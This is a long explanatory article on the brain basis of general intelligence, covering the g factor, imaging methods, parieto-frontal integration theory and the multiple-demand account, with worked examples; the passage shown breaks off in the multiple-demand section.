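# Where intelligence resides in the brain: whole-brain and regional-integration theories, and what they imply for human-level machine intelligence

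## What general intelligence is and how it is looked for in the brain

The neuroscience of intelligence studies what in the brain makes some people better than others at reasoning, remembering, learning and solving problems. Psychologists have measured these differences with mental tests for more than a century, and they largely agree on the patterns in the scores. For a long time, researchers could relate scores to brains only by measuring heads, weighing brains after death or examining patients with brain damage. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which produces pictures of the living brain without surgery or X-rays, now lets them compare the brains of tens of thousands of people with their test results. They disagree about whether the results trace differences in intelligence to a few regions and the communication between them or to the organisation of the brain as a whole.

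"Intelligence" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in conversation. In *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) cite one short definition, "rapid and accurate problem solving", but in practice researchers work with a pattern in test scores. Deary and colleagues also warn that intelligence tests miss many differences between people, including cognitive ones.

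### The general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. In his table, marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, and marks in mathematics correlated at 0.45 with the ability to tell musical pitches apart. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that one doesn't help predict the other.) Psychologists have repeatedly found the same pattern in tests with no obvious content in common. Deary and colleagues report that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century and found positive correlations in all of them, including studies by people who had claimed to find no general factor.

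General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind these positive correlations. To see how researchers extract it, suppose that many people take ten tests and that every test correlates 0.33 with every other. Researchers rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, which makes the total variance 10. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten scores on which people differ most, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. Without this rule, larger weights alone could increase the variance of the sum.

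The best weights are equal because every pair of tests has the same correlation, 0.33. *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) confirms this for any set of tests whose correlations are all equal and positive. Here each weight is 1/√10. The variance of the plain sum of the ten scores is the total of ten variances of 1 and ninety covariances of 0.33, one for each ordered pair of different tests, which is 10 + 29.7 = 39.7. Applying the weights divides this by 10, giving 3.97. The first principal component therefore carries 3.97 of the 10 units of variance, or about 40%.

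For n tests with a common correlation r, the variance of the first component is

1 + (n − 1)r,

a formula that *The Double-Constant Matrix, Centering Matrix and Equicorrelation Matrix* (2021) gives in a slightly different arrangement. Each remaining component has a variance of 1 − r. In the example the other nine components get 0.67 each, less than 7% of the total apiece.

Real test batteries give similar results. Carroll's general component accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more. Deary and colleagues rightly reject Stephen Jay Gould's claim, in *The Mismeasure of Man*, that the general factor is a necessary outcome of the statistical methods. The procedure always returns a first component, but if the correlation in the example were zero, that component would hold only 10% of the variance, no more than any single test contributes. The large share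 comes from the correlations in people's scores. Gould's criticism does apply to the weaker claim that every test reflects g. *What Can We Learn from "Not Much More than g"?* points out that once all the correlations between tests are positive, the first component must correlate positively with every test, so this claim adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate.

The figure of 40% is also given too much weight, since it depends on the number of tests and the method of analysis. With the same correlation of 0.33, the first component would account for 50% of the variance in four tests, but 34% in a hundred. In data from the UK Biobank, a very large health study of British volunteers, four tests correlated with one another at between 0.30 and 0.405. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports that the first principal component accounted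 for 55% of the variance in those tests, while a general factor accounted for 40%. The general factor includes only variance that the tests share, whereas a principal component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

Nobody has settled what g consists of. Most psychologists treat it as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly on tests, but it can also be treated as a consequence of test performance, a summary with no causal force, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains. Test scores could also correlate positively without any common cause if any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, a possibility that *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes as hard to dismiss. Still, g is stable enough to be worth looking for. Two different batteries of diverse tests rank people in nearly the same order,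 and scores at age 11 correlate at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80.

Psychologists arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and speed below it, and single tests at the bottom. They include the middle level because tests of memory, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of speed. Two broad abilities matter for the brain studies. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that depend little on prior knowledge. A typical test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the person works out the rule behind an abstract pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the use of what one has learned, as in tests of vocabulary and general knowledge. Average vocabulary holds fairly steady from young adulthood into old age, while average scores on fluid tests fall from young or middle adulthood onwards.

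Brain researchers are not always careful about which of these they have measured. Ideally, they give a broad battery of tests and compute g from the scores. Some instead use the total score from a mixed test, and others give a single test that correlates strongly with g, often matrix reasoning. A matrix reasoning test is strictly a measure of fluid intelligence used as a proxy for g, and a brain region that matters for matrix puzzles may not matter as much for other mental tasks.

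### What the scanners measure

Structural MRI measures anatomy, such as the size of the whole brain, the volume of a region, or the thickness of the cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain). It is used mainly to study grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the bodies of the nerve cells. Total brain volume correlates with g at about 0.3, according to *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues, 2026). Squaring the correlation shows that volume can account for 9% of the differences in g. MRI cannot show single nerve cells, so the same measurement could have several biological explanations. A larger brain tends to have more nerve cells, but the thickness of the cortex also depends on how densely the cells are packed, how far they branch and how much supporting tissue surrounds them. Thicker cortex can also go with lower scores,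 as it did in studies of ten-year-olds cited by Deary and colleagues.

Diffusion MRI tracks the movement of water in white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect brain regions. Water moves more easily along a fibre than across it. Fractional anisotropy measures how strongly the movement favours one direction, and mean diffusivity measures how much the water moves overall. People with higher anisotropy and lower diffusivity score slightly better on intelligence tests on average. The thickness of the fibres and their fatty insulation both affect these measures, so a difference between two people could come from either or both.

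Software can use the local directions of movement to reconstruct probable routes through the white matter, called streamlines. Buchanan and colleagues warn against treating the number of streamlines between two regions as the number of fibres, because the count depends on how the software samples the tissue and on the size of the tract and the brain. In their data, streamline counts correlated at 0.80 with total brain volume, so a person's brain may look better connected by this measure largely because it is bigger.

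Functional MRI (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby nerve cells by a few seconds. In a task study, people work in the scanner, usually on an easy and a hard version of the same problem, and the researcher looks for regions where the signal rises with difficulty. In a resting study, people do no task. *Higher general intelligence is associated with stable, efficient, and typical dynamic functional brain connectivity patterns* (Ng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used resting scans of 950 young adults, who lay still and looked at a cross for four 15-minute runs, two on each of two days, while the scanner took an image of the brain every 0.72 seconds. Researchers use such recordings to study functional connectivity, the correlation over time between the activity of two regions. This correlation does not prove that the regions are connected, since a third region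 may drive both.

All these methods compare intact brains, so a feature they link to high scores may not be what produces them. Lesion studies provide better evidence about causes. Researchers map the damage in patients who have had a stroke or brain injury, then check which locations go with lower scores. If damage to a region regularly lowers intelligence, that is evidence that the region is needed. Deary and colleagues list two weaknesses of this method. Damage does not fall evenly across the brain, so a study may have too few patients with injuries in some regions to detect effects there. Lesions also often destroy grey and white matter together, so a drop in scores after frontal damage might be due to the lost cortex or to severed fibres beneath it that connected two healthy regions. Separating these explanations would require many patients with damage to only one kind of tissue.

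### Turning a brain into a network

Researchers study connections across the whole brain by treating it as a network, with brain regions as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A map of all these connections is called a connectome. One kind of connectome describes structural connectivity, the white-matter pathways inferred from diffusion MRI, and another describes functional connectivity.

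Building such a map involves many decisions, as in the work of Buchanan and colleagues, who built structural connectomes for 38,824 people in three British cohorts. They divided each brain into 85 regions, which allows 3,570 possible pairs. Because streamlines can appear between regions that have no real connection, they kept only the most consistent 30% of possible edges (1,071) in each cohort. They then kept only the edges that survived in all three cohorts, which left 818, or 22.9% of the possible pairs. They ran the analysis three times, measuring the strength of each edge by the streamline count, the anisotropy along the route, and the diffusivity along the route. The choice of measure matters because the streamline count tracks brain size and the other two hardly do.

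Functional connectomes are simpler to build. Ng and colleagues averaged the signal within each of 360 regions of the cortex. Correlating every pair of regions over a whole session would yield 64,620 edges per person, but they went further and tracked how the pattern changed from moment to moment. Researchers have grown wary of small samples because, with thousands of edges and a hundred people, some edges will correlate with intelligence by luck. Buchanan and colleagues point to evidence that finding reliable associations across the whole brain often takes thousands of participants.

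"Network" can also mean a subset of regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. Three such networks recur in research on intelligence. The frontoparietal network consists of frontal and parietal regions, mostly on the outer side of the brain, that are active together during demanding tasks. The cingulo-opercular network, which also takes part in many kinds of task, centres on the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobes, and on tissue in and around the insula, a patch of cortex inside a deep fold at the side of the brain. The default mode network has its main hubs along the midline and is more active when people rest or let their minds wander than when they concentrate on something in front of them. These labels are not standard. Deary and colleagues count at least four names for roughly the same set of control regions, so researchers who disagree about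 which network matters are sometimes only using different names.

### Differences between people and the basis of an ability

People need legs to walk, but the number of legs explains almost none of the variation in walking speed on a busy pavement, because nearly everyone there has two. Age, fitness and hurry explain it. Someone who studied only the differences between walkers would learn a good deal about fitness but would not find out that walking depends on legs.

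Research on intelligence has the same gap. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that if people did not differ in some characteristic, a study of correlations would find nothing for it, however important it was. A brain region could be indispensable for reasoning and still show no correlation with test scores among healthy adults, because it works about equally well in all of them. Results about differences between people also don't show how much each cause contributes in one person. If genes account for 80% of the differences in height in a population, it does not follow that 80% of any one person's height comes from genes.

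The relationship between two traits within one person can run in the opposite direction from the relationship across people. A person who speeds up their typing makes more mistakes, but faster typists make fewer mistakes than slower ones because skilled typists are both quick and accurate (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024, *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*).

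In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether g appears within individuals as it does across them. They had 101 young adults do nine tasks of speed, memory and working memory on about 100 days over some six months. They then checked whether a person who did unusually well on one task on a given day also did unusually well on the others, and compared the result with the familiar pattern across people. The general factor was much less prominent within persons than between them, and the within-person pattern varied from one person to the next. One reason for the difference is that gene variants differ between people but stay constant within a person, so they can produce correlations only between people. The study does not show how any participant's brain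 solved the tasks, because it too measured only variation in performance. But its results mean that g cannot simply be assumed to be a component inside each head that does a share of the work.

We can still learn something about how an individual mind works from differences between people. As Borsboom and Haslbeck point out, the evidence that smoking causes cancer came largely from comparing people. They advise stating a theory precisely enough to derive what it implies both for differences between people and for processes within one person, and then checking both. Few theories of intelligence and the brain have reached that stage.

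Different methods supply different kinds of evidence. Correlations between brain anatomy and test scores concern differences between people. A task study that finds the same regions active in nearly everyone shows what people have in common, but those regions may not be the ones that separate high scorers from low scorers. Deary and colleagues find a striking resemblance between the regions identified by the two kinds of study. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that one mechanism produced both results. Lesion studies also compare people, but the differences come from injury. They can reveal that intelligence depends on a region even if that region works normally in all healthy people and so doesn't explain the differences among them.

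### Tissue, communication and arrangement

People who ask where intelligence resides often conflate three questions: which tissue matters, how regions exchange information, and whether the relevant property belongs to the network as a whole. Similarly, a train commuter may always be late because a station is badly run, because the line between two good stations is slow, or because the layout routes every passenger through the same junction. In the last case, inspecting each station and line separately could reveal no fault.

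Evidence that many brain regions contribute to intelligence does not show that communication between them matters, or that the arrangement of their connections does. If test scores correlated weakly with the volume of nearly every region, many small local contributions would be enough to explain the result. Arrangement can also vary independently of connection strength. If every region and the strength of every connection stayed the same, but the connections were shuffled to join different regions, the average connection strength, one of the measures that Buchanan and colleagues compute, would not change. Their measure of global efficiency, which depends on how short the paths between regions are, could change a great deal. If only the average tracked intelligence, the claim that intelligence is a property of the whole network would mean little more than that stronger connections help.

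According to parieto-frontal integration theory (P-FIT), which Rex Jung and Richard Haier proposed in 2007, differences in intelligence reflect how well a set of mainly frontal and parietal regions exchange information. Proponents of the multiple-demand account give the central role to the multiple-demand system, a smaller group of frontal and parietal regions that respond to difficulty in almost any task and help control how the rest of the brain carries out that task. In Network Neuroscience Theory, general intelligence arises from the organisation of the whole connectome, and above all from how flexibly the connectome can reconfigure itself as demands change.

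## The theory of integration between frontal and parietal regions

Early imaging studies seemed to link intelligence to almost the whole brain. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (2019) describes one in which IQ scores correlated with the volumes of the cerebrum, the temporal lobes, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, which together make up nearly the whole brain. In *The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory (P-FIT) of intelligence*, Jung and Haier (2007) looked for a more specific pattern in 37 imaging studies with a total of 1,557 participants. They concluded that differences in people's scores on intelligence and reasoning tests correlate with variation in a network of mainly frontal and parietal regions. P-FIT is their account of what this network does when someone solves a problem.

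### Choosing the regions

The 37 studies were hard to compare because they used different methods. Some used functional MRI or positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer to find where the brain is most active. Others measured the concentration of certain chemicals, the condition of the white matter, or the amount of grey matter at each point in the brain. To put the results on one map, Jung and Haier assigned them to Brodmann areas, numbered regions of cortex that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann defined in the early twentieth century by how their cells are arranged.

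They then counted how many studies had implicated each area. According to *Inferring neurocognition using artificial intelligence on brain MRIs* (Hussain, Grant and Ou, 2024), an area entered the theory only if it appeared in more than 25% of the 37 studies, meaning at least ten. The published list has 14 areas. Six are in the frontal lobes, in what the review calls the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Three are in the parietal lobes, two in the temporal lobes and two in the occipital lobes at the back of the head. The last is the anterior cingulate. The review also implicates white matter, in particular the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that arches from the temporal and parietal lobes to the frontal lobes.

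Support for the areas was uneven. More than 70% of the functional studies reported activity in area 7, at the top of the parietal lobe, but an area could be included even if 27 of the 37 studies didn't report it. Counting studies this way also gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of a hundred. The studies averaged only 42 participants, few enough for many of them to miss real effects or report false ones. Some Brodmann areas are also large, so two studies can report the same area when their findings are centimetres apart. The count is a reasonable way to find candidate areas, but it can't show how likely the agreement was to arise by chance.

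### One puzzle in four stages

In one typical matrix-reasoning problem, a person sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right one missing. Every row contains a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, and each figure has one dot in the left column, two in the middle and three in the right. The bottom row begins with a triangle and a circle, so the missing figure is a square with three dots.

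P-FIT divides problem-solving into four stages, and Hussain and colleagues describe the brain areas involved in each. In the first stage, occipital and temporal regions process visual information. Areas 18 and 19, in the visual cortex, do the early processing of lines and shapes, and area 37, on the underside of the brain, helps the person recognise a triangle. If the problem were spoken, regions for hearing and language would do the equivalent work.

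In the second stage, parietal regions turn the eight patches of ink into a more abstract representation. These regions are the angular gyrus (area 39), the supramarginal gyrus (area 40) and the superior parietal lobule (area 7). The representation consists of features that can vary separately, here the type of shape and the number of dots.

In the third stage, the parietal regions exchange information with the frontal lobes while the person tries out rules. This exchange is the "integration" in the theory's name. The person might first guess that the shape depends on the column. The second row contradicts this, so they try the rule that each shape occurs once in every row, which fits. They also need a separate rule for the number of dots.

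The anterior cingulate (area 32) is involved in the fourth stage, when the person has settled on an answer and has to choose it from the options. It helps select that response and suppress the alternatives, which usually include tempting wrong answers, such as a square with two dots.

All four stages depend on white matter to carry information quickly and without errors from the back of the brain to the front. One person could therefore do worse than another because a region works poorly or because regions that work well are poorly connected.

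The order of the stages is Jung and Haier's interpretation, based on what else neuroscientists know about the areas. Counting which areas appear in which studies doesn't show the order in which they act, and the fMRI signal is too slow to separate steps that may take a fraction of a second. The stages also don't explain by themselves why people differ. Everyone who solves the puzzle has to see it, abstract from it, test rules and choose an answer, and people could differ at any of these stages or in the connections between them.

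### The case for the theory

Before 2007, this literature consisted of separate results from small studies. Deary and colleagues describe P-FIT as a trellis on which to hang diverse findings, and organizing those findings is probably its main achievement. It showed that results from different instruments overlapped more than they had seemed to. Such agreement is stronger evidence than the same number of results from one instrument, because the methods have different sources of error. For example, a quirk of blood flow could produce a false result in an fMRI study, but it would not make grey matter in the same region look thicker or thinner.

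Jung and Haier also compared their list with evidence from sources other than imaging of healthy people. They considered patients with bullet and shrapnel wounds, patients whose surgeons had cut connections in the frontal lobes or removed part of a temporal lobe, and people who had lost language after brain damage, as well as studies of which brain regions are under strong genetic influence. They judged that P-FIT explained much of this evidence economically.

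The theory was specific enough to test. In *Gray matter correlates of fluid, crystallized, and spatial intelligence*, Colom, Haier and colleagues (2009) gave 100 Spanish adults a broad battery of tests. They found that g was related to grey matter largely in the regions P-FIT predicts, with some exceptions, such as a frontal region that helps control eye movements.

*Where smart brains are different* (Basten, Hilger and Fiebach, 2015) checked the theory more rigorously. It replaced the counting of studies with a statistical meta-analysis, which tests whether the locations reported by separate studies lie closer together than expected by chance, and it analysed studies of brain activity and grey matter separately. The activity studies converged mainly on frontal and parietal regions, as P-FIT predicts, but these regions hardly overlapped with those where grey matter correlated with intelligence.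 Jung and Haier had pooled both kinds of evidence, and the meta-analysis suggests that some of the agreement they saw arose because the brain areas they used were so broad.

In 2017, Jung and Haier said that independent studies with much larger samples and several measures of intelligence had supported the key aspects of P-FIT. That is fair for the broad claim that frontal and parietal regions matter, but the theory's claims about communication between those regions and about stages of processing had much less direct support.

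### Objections from the commentators

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the review with short responses from other researchers (Cambridge University Press, 2007). One response was titled *Inherent limits on the identification of a neural basis for general intelligence*, and another *Intelligence? What intelligence?* *Beautiful minds (i.e., brains) and the neural basis of intelligence*, the two authors' reply, noted that the objections ranged from the review's narrow focus on brain imaging to the variety of definitions of intelligence, and defended P-FIT as a framework for testing hypotheses about how the brain relates to intelligence and reasoning.

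The studies' inconsistent definitions of intelligence were a problem. Some of the 37 studies correlated brain measurements with full IQ scores, while others recorded activity during a single kind of reasoning task, and either kind of result could put an area on the list. A region that helps people inspect pictures might look like a region for intelligence simply because so many of the tasks were visual.

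Haier later found evidence that the locations where grey matter correlated with g depended partly on which tests were used to compute g. In *Gray matter and intelligence factors* (2009), he and his colleagues used data from 6,292 people who had taken eight cognitive tests, 40 of whom also had brain scans. If two versions of g rank people in nearly the same order but correlate with grey matter in different places, either the samples are too small to locate g reliably or different brain features can lead to the same level of ability.

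### Regions and connections that the theory left out

Large structural studies have linked intelligence to four regions that are not prominent in P-FIT: the insula, the posterior cingulate, the precuneus (on the inner face of the parietal lobe) and the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain). *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which studied thousands of middle-aged and older volunteers, reported some of the strongest regional correlations with g for the volumes of the insula, the thalamus, and frontal and temporal regions. White matter connected to the thalamus also correlated with g.

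Brain size explains part of this spread. People with larger brains tend to have larger versions of every region, so a study with enough participants will find small correlations in many places. But brain size can't explain all of it, because some regions correlate with g more strongly than others, and the strongest include several that P-FIT omits. P-FIT also has no place for the thalamus, which a theory about communication between distant parts of the cortex should include, because so much of that communication passes through it. The review behind P-FIT was organised around Brodmann areas, which cover only the cortex, so it was likely to leave out anything beneath it.

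The posterior cingulate and precuneus are also hubs of the default mode network. Hearne, Mattingley and Cocchi (2016) found further evidence that this network is involved in intelligence in *Functional brain networks related to individual differences in human intelligence at rest*. They reasoned that if P-FIT describes a lasting feature of the brain, connections within the frontoparietal system should correlate with intelligence even when people are at rest.

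They first plotted the connections reported in four earlier resting-state studies, which had 207 participants in total, on a common map. The connections involved visual regions and the default mode network as well as frontoparietal regions.

They then analysed resting scans of 317 unrelated adults aged 22 to 36 from the Human Connectome Project, a large American effort to map brain connections. They divided the cortex into 333 regions, which gave 55,278 pairs. Because testing each pair separately would have produced many false positives, they kept the connections most strongly related to participants' scores on a matrix test and a vocabulary test, and checked whether these formed a larger cluster than chance would produce. They found one such cluster, mostly within and between the frontoparietal and default mode networks, and people with stronger connectivity in it had higher scores.

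The average strength of the connections in the cluster correlated with intelligence at 0.38. That figure certainly overestimates the correlation in new people, because the researchers selected the connections for their relationship to the same people's scores. The cluster only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.032 on two versions of the test. The results also conflict with some of the earlier studies, which linked weaker connectivity between default mode and attention regions to higher intelligence. Hearne and colleagues found no negative associations, even with looser thresholds, but they suggest that their method may have missed isolated connections because it looks for clusters.

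This is limited evidence against P-FIT, because the theory's stages describe a person working on a problem, and a brain at rest could be organised differently. Hearne and colleagues therefore proposed extending the theory to cover how interactions between networks change with what the person is doing. Scans of people at rest can't show whether the default mode network helps them reason or whether people who reason well merely have different resting activity. Answering that requires scanning people while they take an intelligence test.

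### Recording the brain during an intelligence test

Thiele, Faskowitz and colleagues (2025) carried out such a study in *Decoding the human brain during intelligence testing*. Rex Jung, one of the researchers, supervised the collection of the fMRI data. After excluding people with too much head movement or too little usable data, they had scans of 67 adults aged 18 to 29, who had solved 30 of Raven's matrix problems in the scanner. Participants saw each problem for up to 15 seconds without the answer options, pressed a button when they had a solution, and then chose one of four answers.

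The researchers divided the cortex into 200 regions and grouped these into seven established networks. They then calculated two measures for each region from its functional connectivity during the test. Degree is the total strength of a region's connections. Often the word refers to a simple count of connections, but here stronger connections counted for more. The participation coefficient measures how evenly the connections are spread over the different networks:

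participation = 1 − Σ (k(m) / k)²

Here k is the region's degree, k(m) is the part of it that goes to network m, and the sum runs over all seven networks. Suppose a region has a total connection strength of 12. If all 12 units go to its own network, the participation coefficient is 1 − (12/12)² = 0. If 3 units go to each of four networks, it is 1 − 4 × (3/12)² = 0.75. The region's degree is the same in both cases, but in the second it can exchange information with four networks instead of one.

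After the researchers corrected for testing 200 regions, degree was not significantly related to test scores in any of them, but the participation coefficient was in several. The strongest positive correlations were in the left and right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (0.48 and 0.42) and the left and right inferior parietal lobules (0.43 and 0.41). People with higher scores tended to have frontal and parietal regions whose connections were spread more evenly across the brain's networks.

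The researchers tested whether the effect was concentrated in P-FIT's regions by comparing the 42 regions that overlap with the theory's frontal, parietal and anterior cingulate areas with the remaining 158. The average correlation between participation and scores was higher in the 42. When they shuffled the labels at random 10,000 times, a difference that large was rare (p = 0.002). The test probably overstates the significance, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar values and random shuffling does not preserve that similarity. Still, it is one of the few direct comparisons between P-FIT's regions and the rest of the cortex.

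The study is evidence that diverse connections matter, but much weaker evidence that total strength does not. In the regions where the trend for degree was strongest, degree correlated with scores at between 0.25 and 0.31, in the same direction as participation. With 67 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.12 or more, so the gap between 0.31 and participation's 0.43 may mean nothing. Luck has also probably inflated the results in the regions that passed a strict test among 200 candidates.

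Bruzzone, Lumaca and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociated brain functional connectivity of fast versus slow frequencies underlying individual differences*, did find differences in degree. They compared people with high and average fluid intelligence, 67 in the analysis of white matter and 66 in an analysis of resting brain activity, which they recorded from the brain's magnetic fields. The high-scoring group had stronger connections in the white matter and in several of the slower rhythms of brain activity, but weaker ones in the fastest rhythm. The study's sample was as small as that of Thiele and colleagues, and neither team has replicated its result in a new sample.

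Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The 2025 study measured both brain activity and intelligence during the same test in the scanner. Someone who gave up on the harder problems would have scored lower and had different brain activity for the rest of the 15 seconds. Diverse connections may help people solve problems, but they may also result from the effort of solving them.

Thiele and colleagues also used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can follow much faster changes than fMRI. They analyzed EEG from a separate group of 131 people, who took a 36-item version of the test. Higher scorers had more complex, less predictable signals at slower timescales, at electrodes over most of the head. At fast timescales, the trend was in the opposite direction but was weak and not statistically significant. The researchers associate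 slow signals with communication over long distances in the brain, and they interpret the result as a sign that this communication is more flexible in higher scorers. They infer this flexibility from signal complexity. Because the EEG and fMRI data came from different people, the study also can't show that people with more diverse connections have more complex signals.

All four of the frontal and parietal regions with the strongest positive results belong to the default mode network and overlap with P-FIT's areas. A region can belong to both because P-FIT's areas come from a map of cell types, while the default mode network comes from a map of which regions are active together. The network spans several lobes, including parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. Evidence for its role therefore sometimes concerns regions that P-FIT already included, and changes the account of which other regions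 they work with.

### A regional or a distributed theory

Later writers disagree about what kind of theory P-FIT is. Hussain and colleagues say it places intelligence in large, connected networks instead of isolated structures. Bruzzone and colleagues object that it tends to localise the main areas involved and does not treat the brain as one dynamic network. Thiele and colleagues call it "localizationist", although they also describe communication between regions as central to it.

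P-FIT can be described as distributed or regional, depending on the theory it is compared with. It is distributed compared with the idea that intelligence sits in the frontal lobes, since it includes areas in all four lobes, and Jung and Haier wrote of "a distributed network". It is regional compared with Network Neuroscience Theory, because it names a set of areas and implies that the rest of the cortex matters less. But the 42 regions that Thiele and colleagues matched to P-FIT make up about a fifth of their map, even without P-FIT's temporal and occipital areas. The more of the brain a theory includes, the easier it is for a new finding to fall within its areas.

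P-FIT is about how well brain regions exchange information, but most of the methods in the 2007 review measured regions one at a time. Hearne and colleagues point out that studies comparing activity during easy and hard problems can identify separate regions but are insensitive to the integration of information between them. Measuring the volume of a parietal region has the same limitation. The review's evidence was therefore stronger for its list of regions than for integration between them. Supporters of the multiple-demand system more or less accept the list while doubting the theory, since they work with many of the same regions but explain their role differently.

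If P-FIT is right about integration, the quality of communication among its areas should predict test scores better than the size or activity of those areas does, and better than communication among other parts of the cortex. The 2025 results fit this only in part. The regions involved were those P-FIT names, but the connections that tracked intelligence ran from them to other networks. Thiele and colleagues, who read P-FIT as a theory of efficient communication within the parieto-frontal network, present their finding as an extension of the theory. This is a considerable extension because, if frontal and parietal hubs matter for their links to everything else, their contribution can't be understood without the rest of the brain.

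## The theory of a control system that serves many tasks

The neuroscientist John Duncan studies many of the same frontal and parietal regions as Jung and Haier but explains their role differently. In P-FIT, different regions handle different stages of a problem, whereas Duncan proposes that one small group of regions takes part in every stage of almost every demanding task. These regions help break the task into parts and bring together what each part needs, and people with higher fluid intelligence do this better.

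### From lateral frontal cortex to a wider system

In 2000, Duncan and colleagues used positron emission tomography to test whether g depends on many brain functions or on a few. They chose spatial, verbal and perceptual-motor tasks that correlate strongly with g, and compared each with a similar task that correlates weakly. The strongly correlated tasks produced extra activity mainly in the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, in one or both hemispheres. The pattern was much the same in all three comparisons, although the tasks had little content in common. If g reflected a broad sample of mental functions, the extra activity should have appeared all over the brain.

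The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that Duncan's study did not show that frontal cortex is the basis of intelligence, only that its activity rises during certain kinds of problem-solving. Science News' *Looking for the brain's g force* reports that he also pointed to other studies in which people with high IQs had less frontal activity while solving problems. The activity in Duncan's study didn't depend on how well each volunteer did, so it could not explain why some did better than others.

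In *Process Overlap Theory*, Kovacs and Conway (2016) add that the tasks measured fluid reasoning, so the study located fluid intelligence and not g. The two are hard to tell apart in test scores. Kovacs and Conway cite a review of 14 studies in which the factors for g and fluid intelligence correlated at 0.93 or higher. But g also summarises tests of vocabulary and knowledge, which depend less on frontal cortex, so g and fluid intelligence may rank people in nearly the same order while depending on different brain regions.

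By 2010, Duncan had widened his claim from lateral frontal cortex to the multiple-demand system. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, this system consists of cortex along a groove on the outer side of each frontal lobe and along another in the parietal lobe, the front of the insula and adjacent tissue, and a region on the inner face of the frontal lobes that includes part of the anterior cingulate. Duncan argued in *The multiple-demand (MD) system of the primate brain* that people reach their goals by assembling a series of sub-tasks into "structured mental programs", and that the multiple-demand system defines and controls the parts of these programs.

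Duncan, Assem and Shashidhara (2020), in *Integrated intelligence from distributed brain activity*, describe the system's function more exactly. They propose that fluid intelligence depends on a core process of focus and integration, which arranges the components of each mental operation into the structure that the operation requires. Integration is as central to their account as it is to P-FIT, but they try to specify what the brain has to integrate at each moment.

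### Solving a puzzle part by part

Kovacs and Conway discuss a number puzzle that illustrates the mechanism. The series begins 2, 4, 8, and the person must choose the next number from 9, 12, 14 and 20.

The overall goal is to find a rule that fits the series and leads to one of the options. That is too much to do at once, so the person starts with a smaller goal, finding how each number leads to the next. For this they need the three numbers and what they know about arithmetic, and they can ignore the options. Doubling fits the series and gives 16 as the next number.

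Control then passes to the second part, which is to look for 16 among the options. The person now needs the options and the number 16, but no longer needs the rule that produced it. Since 16 isn't there, they have to return to the first part and find a different rule while suppressing the idea of doubling. They look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are 2 and 4. If the next difference is 6, the next number is 8 + 6 = 14, which is one of the options.

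In Duncan's account, the multiple-demand system is active throughout, but what its activity represents changes from part to part. The contents of each part must also be arranged correctly. In the last step, 8 must be the starting number and 6 the amount to add, and a person who remembered both numbers but not their roles could not finish the sum. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* presents the proposal that the regions encode a model of the important events in a task, joined by the roles and relationships that the next action requires.

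A person can therefore know all the arithmetic in the puzzle and still fail it. They might keep returning to doubling, lose track of 16 before checking the options, or forget that the answer has to be one of the four. On this account, people with low fluid intelligence fail hard problems mainly because they organise the parts badly, even when they could do each part separately.

*Integrated Intelligence from Distributed Brain Activity* identifies features that would suit the system to this work. The system consists of nine patches of cortex spread over the frontal and parietal lobes and the area where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, so it has access to many kinds of information. The patches are somewhat specialised, and strong connections between them could allow the system to combine what each one handles. These features show that the system could integrate information, but not how.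 Duncan and his co-authors say that the data support their account only in broad outline.

### The same regions in unlike tasks

The main evidence for the system comes from studies that compare easy and hard versions of different tasks. Kovacs and Conway describe an early review by Duncan and Adrian Owen, which covered 20 imaging studies of spatial, verbal and other tasks and found very similar frontal activity across different kinds of demand. Such reviews can overstate the overlap, because the exact position of brain regions varies from person to person and averaging over many people blurs these differences. Two tasks could activate neighbouring but separate patches in every individual and still appear to activate the same patch in the average.

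Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher dealt with this problem in 2013 by looking for overlap within each person's brain. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes their design. Participants did seven tasks, each in an easy and a hard version. In one, they read sentences or strings of made-up words. Others tested memory for words or locations, arithmetic, and the ability to ignore misleading information, as in the Stroop task, where people see the name of one colour printed in another and must name the ink colour. The expected frontal and parietal regions responded to demand across the seven tasks in individual brains, so blurring cannot explain the overlap in the earlier studies.

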